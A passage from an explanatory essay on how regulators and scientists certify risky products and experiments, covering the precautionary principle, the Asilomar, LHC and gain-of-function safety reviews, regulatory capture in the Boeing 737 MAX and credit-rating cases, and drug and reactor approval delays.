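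Reviews became slow. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time for reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. In National Law Review figures covering 1,163 reviews, the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. Of 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and six said the delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The companies want faster approvals and are not a representative sample, but the effect is plausible because customers who can't wait for a new substance will keep using the old one, even if it is more dangerous.

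The requirement for a finding was probably not the only cause of delay. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reported that the EPA blamed a shortage of staff and money, while the auditors blamed the lack of a standard process. The GAO also found that the EPA had missed all but one of the later deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals it reviewed under the reformed act. Slow reviews therefore kept new chemicals off the market while companies could generally go on selling existing ones, regardless of how dangerous either were.

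The American rules may change again. More than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

### Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

REACH cites the precautionary principle as its basis, but people use that name for several rules that can give different answers. To see how the rules differ, suppose a company develops a crop treatment with a 90% chance of preventing 2,000 deaths from hunger. Some ecologists fear that it could spread through the soil and cause a famine that kills ten million people. Pessimists put the chance of this at one in 1,000, optimists put it at one in a million, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is right.

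The expected benefit is 1,800 lives saved. The expected loss is 10,000 lives if the pessimists are right and 10 if the optimists are. Anyone comparing only expected lives saved and lost should stop the treatment if the pessimists have more than about an 18% chance of being right. A regulator working under the benzene standard might have to show that this chance was above 50%. If it were between 18% and 50%, the treatment would then stay on sale even though, on average, it would kill more people than it saved.

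The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations summit, contains the best-known weak version of the principle. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open who carries the burden of proof and how strong the evidence must be. In the crop case, a government could not reject a cheap precaution, such as trying the treatment on an isolated island first, merely because ecologists disagree, but it could still approve the treatment. The benzene decision is compatible with this version, since Stevens did not ask for certainty either. Some AI developers later followed reasoning similar to the declaration's when they added protections before they knew whether a model was dangerous enough to need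 them.

The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists agreed at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998, is stronger. If an activity raises threats of harm, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The crop company would therefore have to show that its treatment was safe, but the statement sets no standard of proof. The company could easily show that a famine was unlikely, because even the pessimists put the chance at one in 1,000, but no amount of evidence would let it rule a famine out. Critics usually assume that the proponent must rule out harm.

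### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Banning the crop treatment also raises a threat of harm, because 2,000 people may die of hunger without it. A regulator that must avoid any option not proved safe can therefore neither allow the treatment nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and neglect others. He does not object to the weak version.

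Events after the lead rules partly support him. In the 1980s and 1990s, an additive called MTBE replaced lead in American petrol. It reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. *MTBE* (McGarity, 2019) examines five decisions at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, so one could also conclude that regulators took too little care over the substitute. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider the danger of substitutes before it prohibited an additive, but the court in the lead case thought that, on its face, this requirement did not apply because the rules only limited lead.

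A defender of the Wingspread Statement could reply that it concerns activities, and that refusing to approve something is not an activity. This reading gives the regulator a definite answer, but only by favouring existing practices. It would have kept asbestos in use by blocking a new, safer substitute that nobody had yet proved safe.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, avoids the contradiction by limiting the principle to a small class of cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends maximin, the rule of choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad, when four conditions hold. The first three come from the philosopher John Rawls, and Gardiner added the last to exclude far-fetched fears:

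- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about any gain beyond what the cautious course guarantees.
- The other courses could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

The crop treatment seems to meet the conditions on probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, and it meets the one on realism if the ecologists can describe a credible way for the famine to happen. But the principle also requires that people care little about the potential gains, and most people would care about saving 2,000 lives. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply here, although it would forbid the treatment if the only benefit were greener lawns. This restriction keeps the principle consistent, but it also excludes the hardest disputes over risky new products, in which the benefits are large and likely.

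Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, covers more cases in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a template that people fill in by stating how bad a harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution should follow. He also requires the precaution to be proportional, which means that the same version of the principle must not forbid it, and that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet this condition.

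A version of the precautionary principle that covers credible threats to at least a million lives supports a ban on the crop treatment. It does not forbid the ban, because the ban puts only 2,000 lives at risk. If an island trial would protect people about as well at a lower cost, Steel would prefer the trial. If the threshold were 1,000 lives, the ban would itself count as a threat, and the principle could not recommend it. Proportionality removes the contradiction, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. Steel's preference for cheaper precautions also resembles the "least burdensome" clause in the chemicals act. That clause did so much damage because the EPA had to prove that every milder alternative was inadequate. A legislature that adopted Steel's test could put that burden of proof on the company instead.

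Sunstein proposed his own rule for catastrophic harm in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Regulators should compare expected losses and gains when experts can estimate the probabilities, perhaps with an extra margin against catastrophe. If experts can't estimate them, regulators may act to avoid the worst outcome, after considering what would be lost by taking the precaution and what new risks it would create. The worst outcome is 2,000 deaths if the crop treatment is banned and ten million if it is approved, so a regulator that trusted neither group's figures would have good reason to ban it or confine it to a trial. A regulator that gave the two groups equal weight would reach the same answer, because it would expect approval to cause about 5,000 deaths from famine and save 1,800 lives.

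The two approaches no longer agree if the pessimists' figure is one in 10,000. Equal weighting then gives about 500 expected deaths, and the treatment goes ahead unless the extra margin is large. A regulator that considered both figures guesswork would still have reason to stop it. Sunstein's rule can therefore give opposite answers depending on whether the regulator accepts the experts' numbers as estimates, and a company and its critics will usually disagree about that too.

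## How scientists cleared experiments with extreme risks, 1974 to 2017

Scientists have several times had to decide whether their own experiments could cause an unprecedented disaster. In the 1940s, physicists working on the atomic bomb calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Later scientists had to assess the risks of bacteria carrying foreign genes, a particle collider, and viruses that researchers had deliberately made more contagious. No law specified how strong the proof of safety had to be in these cases, so the people involved had to decide for themselves.

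### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried that a bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or part of a cancer-causing virus, and then spread. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards.

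About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether this voluntary pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. The scientists at the meeting didn't try to show that the work was safe.

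| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, microbes that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened microbes |

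The participants said a few experiments should wait, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change with experience. Nobody could say whether a new organism would cause an epidemic if it escaped, but researchers could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and containment let them rely on that test.

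The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, although other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how the agency relaxed them. In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for some experiments with a laboratory strain of E. coli used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. By then many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. The agency's advisory committee declined to make the remaining rules voluntary, and they stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

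The main criticism of this process is that the researchers judged themselves. The scientists at Asilomar stood to gain from the work, and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier Asilomar meeting that scientists who believed in their mission against cancer ought "to accept some risk". David Baltimore, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, was one of the two scientists who proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary.

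Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, and many scientists resented this. In 1978 the government transferred his power to appoint the advisory committee to a cabinet secretary. It also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

The researchers' first rules for recombinant DNA experiments seem to have been too strict. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain could start an epidemic. The guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. Fredrickson ran NIH, which paid for the research, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account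 suggests that a narrow group of judges can err through too much caution as well as too little. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter. Containment would not have helped against either, so the physicists had to argue that neither disaster could happen.

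CERN asked a panel of six physicists, one from CERN and five from other European institutions, to study the question. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) concluded that any black hole would evaporate almost at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a critical history of the dispute, nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 two physicists, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, wrote that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

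CERN then commissioned a second report, which relied less on Hawking's theory. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared the collider with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the planet since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors, so the cosmic rays that had already hit the Earth were equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes.

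This comparison has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast. A black hole with no electric charge could fly straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, some of which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, those white dwarfs would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can still see them. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the argument depended on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

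Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety report worked in CERN's theory division, including Mangano, whose own paper the report relied on. The president of CERN's governing council asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an "independent opinion", and the committee gave the job to five physicists. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the work as "a much stronger safety proof". The claims grew stronger as the work moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety report found "no conceivable danger", and the committee excluded "any possibility" of danger.

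In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some risk remained, and proposed that CERN raise the collider's power in small steps. Giddings and Mangano published a rebuttal within 19 days, and CERN switched the machine on in September. CERN had accepted that it had to prove the collider was safe, but it chose who would judge the proof and never said how strong the proof had to be.

The collider's years of running without visible harm since then do not by themselves show that it is safe, because in one scenario that Giddings and Mangano considered, a stable black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. So confidence in the collider's safety still has to come from the argument about stars.

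### Allowing for a flawed argument

The confidence an argument can provide is limited by the chance that it contains a mistake. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the physics supports that number, physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

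As with the assessor who was only 90% sure of an estimate, the overall risk depends on what could happen if the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only the first probability on the right-hand side. Suppose the report claims a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is one in 1,000.

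- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
- If it is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Even if the report had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be one in a million, because only the first part would fall to zero.

The true rate of flawed arguments may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Physicists may be more careful, but they have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of four to eight megatons, but they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion reached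 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety argument for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, also had a flaw. In 1999 physicists put the risk from strangelets there below two in a billion per year, and wrote that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

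The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no grounds for assuming such a low figure and thought the 2008 report should not settle the question.

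CERN's defenders could reply that several unlikely things, which the Scientific Policy Committee listed, would all have to be true: space would need extra dimensions of a peculiar kind, black holes would have to be stable, and they would have to lose their electric charge through a process closely related to the one that had failed to make them evaporate. This is a good reason to think the missing number is small, but nobody at CERN published an estimate.

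A second argument protects only against flaws that it doesn't share with the first. If the two are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk from flaws drops from one in a million to one in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, it drops only to about one in ten million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several lines of defence, but the same two people had written all of them. Ord and colleagues also recommended setting up a rival team to try to demonstrate the danger. Plaga came closest to doing that, without being asked.

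Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the risks cancel out. The correction also makes little difference when the claimed risk is already large, since it might only turn 10% into 10.001%.

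### Gain-of-function research

Accidents with dangerous microbes, unlike the creation of black holes, are known to happen. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it from birds, but it did not spread between humans. Earlier, in 2011, two research teams had reported altering it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. After an outcry, flu researchers paused such work in January 2012, and a year later they themselves declared the pause over.

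The government imposed the next pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that in October 2014 the White House stopped funding projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, often called gain-of-function research. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and it exempted work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

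Scientists disagreed about what the policy should require. One group wanted a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" before anyone created more such viruses. Another replied that the work could be done safely, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to compare reliably with the risks. NIH hired an outside company, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016. Two of the firm's staff later published an article whose title, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, suggests how thin the evidence was (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). A federal advisory board then proposed a review process, and the White House issued guidance based on it in January 2017.

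The guidance set no maximum risk. A department had to review any project reasonably expected to enhance a pathogen into one that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The reviewers had to sit above the agency that wanted to fund the work, and that agency could not fund a project they rejected. They had to find, among other things, that:

- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic
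- no equally effective and safer method could answer the same question
- the laboratory could do the work safely and respond to accidents
- the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks.

Epstein considers the first condition especially important because studying a virus that would never have arisen outside the laboratory offers little protection against future pandemics, yet the virus could still escape and start one. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the process in December 2017, ending the pause for its own research. By then the government had settled who would judge each project and which questions they had to ask, but nobody had shown that the research was safe.

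Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded the third without its riskiest part, and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, or that most of this research may never have reached the reviewers.

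A funding agency could keep a project from the reviewers by deciding that the definition did not cover it. NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 process applied to it. Epstein thinks the wording of the policy left NIH free to make that decision. NIH did require the institute to stop and report back if a new virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. NIH says the viruses in this project were too different genetically to have produced the one that causes COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed. Privately funded research was outside the review process altogether.

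## Captured certifiers and stalled approvals, 1971 to 2020

A certifier that is close to the people it judges, as NIH was to the virus researchers it funded, may approve too much. The usual remedies are stricter proof, more reviewers and heavier blame for mistakes. All of these slow approval, and can end with nobody ever declaring the standard met. Common ways to reduce delay are setting deadlines, charging applicants fees and handing work to the applicant's own staff, but these can lead the certifier to approve too much again.

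### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

A certifier is captured when it serves those it judges, or a political patron, instead of the public. This suspicion dates back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while hardly supervising them, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged.

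George Stigler, a Chicago economist, made a general theory of this in 1971. *The theory of economic regulation* argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies most want the state to use its power to keep out competitors. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but they preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner.

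Voters put up with this because they are hard to organise. If a rule moves $100 million from 100 million customers to ten companies, each customer loses a dollar and each company gains $10 million. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mostly on short journeys, and the limits were looser in states where the average rail journey was long. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

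This shows that the rules suited the railways, which is weaker than showing that the railways obtained them. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict
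- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

Olney's letter fails this test because it only predicts what the regulator would do. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are more common. They also distinguish weak capture from strong. If a regulator's rules save 200 lives a year but would save 220 if it were less friendly to the industry, they would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulator or start again.

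Companies can influence a certifier without bribery, and officials may not notice it happening. A company may pay the certifier's fees or be free to choose a more lenient certifier. Officials may go easy on a company that could later hire them. A certifier may depend on the company's product experts and gradually adopt their assumptions. Companies can also ask politicians to pressure the certifier through its budget or its leaders, and politicians may do the same for their own purposes.

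### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed its handling in some conditions. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

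The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017, relying heavily on "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this reliance grew. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated it to Boeing in the last few months of the process.

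The FAA also lacked important facts:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new, they wrote, might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.
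- In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. Hours later an FAA official, who didn't know about the change, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a strong reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

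Boeing said it had told the FAA many times about the wider range of MCAS, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. No rule required Boeing to report the simulator result. However, an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the change.

The inquiries agreed that the process had failed, though nobody had clearly departed from it. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. It also found that the system did not ensure Boeing's representatives were independent enough. A draft FAA review after the first crash had found gaps in what Boeing disclosed but no breach of the rules.

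The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this "regulatory capture", but the evidence only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The 2013 plan is unusually good proof that Boeing staff wanted to avoid scrutiny, but a company can mislead an honest regulator. Better evidence of capture comes from cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. In an internal survey, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". It is harder to show that Boeing caused the growth in delegation, because the law allowed it and the FAA had too few engineers. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, since American airlines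 had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the representatives and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Approvals then slowed. Boeing first flew a smaller version, the MAX 7, in 2018, and the FAA had still not certified it at the end of 2024, although an unsolved problem with the engines' anti-icing system explains part of the wait.

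### Who pays and who chooses

Too much else went wrong with the 737 MAX to isolate the effect of having Boeing employ the checkers. Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers, but the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched. Its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to earn it high fees or came from weaker borrowers, where it had the strongest incentive to rate generously.

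By the 2000s, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could also take their business to whichever rating agency gave the highest ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006. Poor models and an unexpected fall in house prices contributed to the downgrades, so the fees banks paid the agencies were not the only cause. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to securities. The final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the idea.

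Four economists had meanwhile begun testing a similar reform on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, went on selecting and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

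- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one while still passing dirty plants under the old, so their incentives mattered more than their skill or character.

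The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients will slant their reports, and that changing the incentives can fix this quickly. It cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement. The results may also carry over less well to other kinds of certification, because checking was easy here. The limit was a number, a second engineer could measure the same chimney, and there were plenty of auditors to choose from. If only a handful of people understand a product, there are few auditors to assign at random.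 If experts disagree about what to measure, it is hard to tell a dishonest report from a difference of opinion. Even independent auditors would have missed the fault in MCAS unless they had known about the simulator test and the redesign.

### Blame and the drug lag

A regulator with no ties to industry can still make bad decisions, because the public notices some mistakes much more than others. If a reviewer approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the reviewer's signature is on the file. Patients who die waiting for a good drug die of the disease they already had, and few of their families learn that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told Congress in 1974 that he could find no congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that there had been too many hearings about approvals to count.

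Suppose a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would do equal harm, so that the D / (D + B) rule sets the threshold at 50%. A reviewer who takes all the blame for a wrong approval but only a tenth of the blame for a wrong refusal will act as if the ratio were 10:1 and require 91%. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage it causes has the opposite bias. The reviewer's bias weakens when the people waiting for an approval know that the delay affects them. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon loosened its rules for life-threatening diseases.

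Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 drug law and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the relationship between demand for medicines and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have been introduced without the law. The predicted number hardly fell after 1962, so he attributed nearly the whole drop to the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He thought that, on balance, it hurt patients about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

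Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the stricter American rules, those rules cut productivity by a further half. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the one Peltzman found.

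Peltzman's count also gave minor variations on old drugs the same weight as breakthroughs, and the FDA maintained that the supply of important drugs had held up. Early access also carried risks. British patients could take practolol, a heart drug, from 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American regulators had never approved it. The law fairly clearly delayed useful drugs, but the evidence doesn't settle whether patients lost overall.

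A regulator that delays or refuses many applications can still be captured by the industry it regulates. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later point that large companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. A demanding standard therefore keeps out competitors, which is what Stigler thought an industry would want.

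### The gap in American reactor approvals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and February 2012. Its critics treat this as the clearest case of a standard that nobody could meet. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission rewrote many of its rules, and owners had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants while the interest on their loans mounted.

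But the commission can only approve reactors that somebody applies to build, and it received no application for a new plant from the late 1970s until 2007. Orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, when an oil crisis sharply slowed the growth of electricity demand. High interest rates then made plants that took a decade to build very expensive.

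*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

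Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 new reactors, and owners have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unattractive. This is good evidence that getting a licence was no longer the main obstacle. The rules may still have limited construction, because meeting them can help make a reactor too expensive to build, and companies that expect a long review may never apply.

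### Remedies for delay

The best-studied remedy is the US drug law of 1992, which made companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines, with an initial goal of reviewing 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons hardly changed, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

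*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of about 56,000. The FDA's review deadlines may still have caused some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to develop serious safety problems. FDA staff disputed the data. Some of these drugs may also have been harder cases, which would take longer to review and have more problems even without a deadline.

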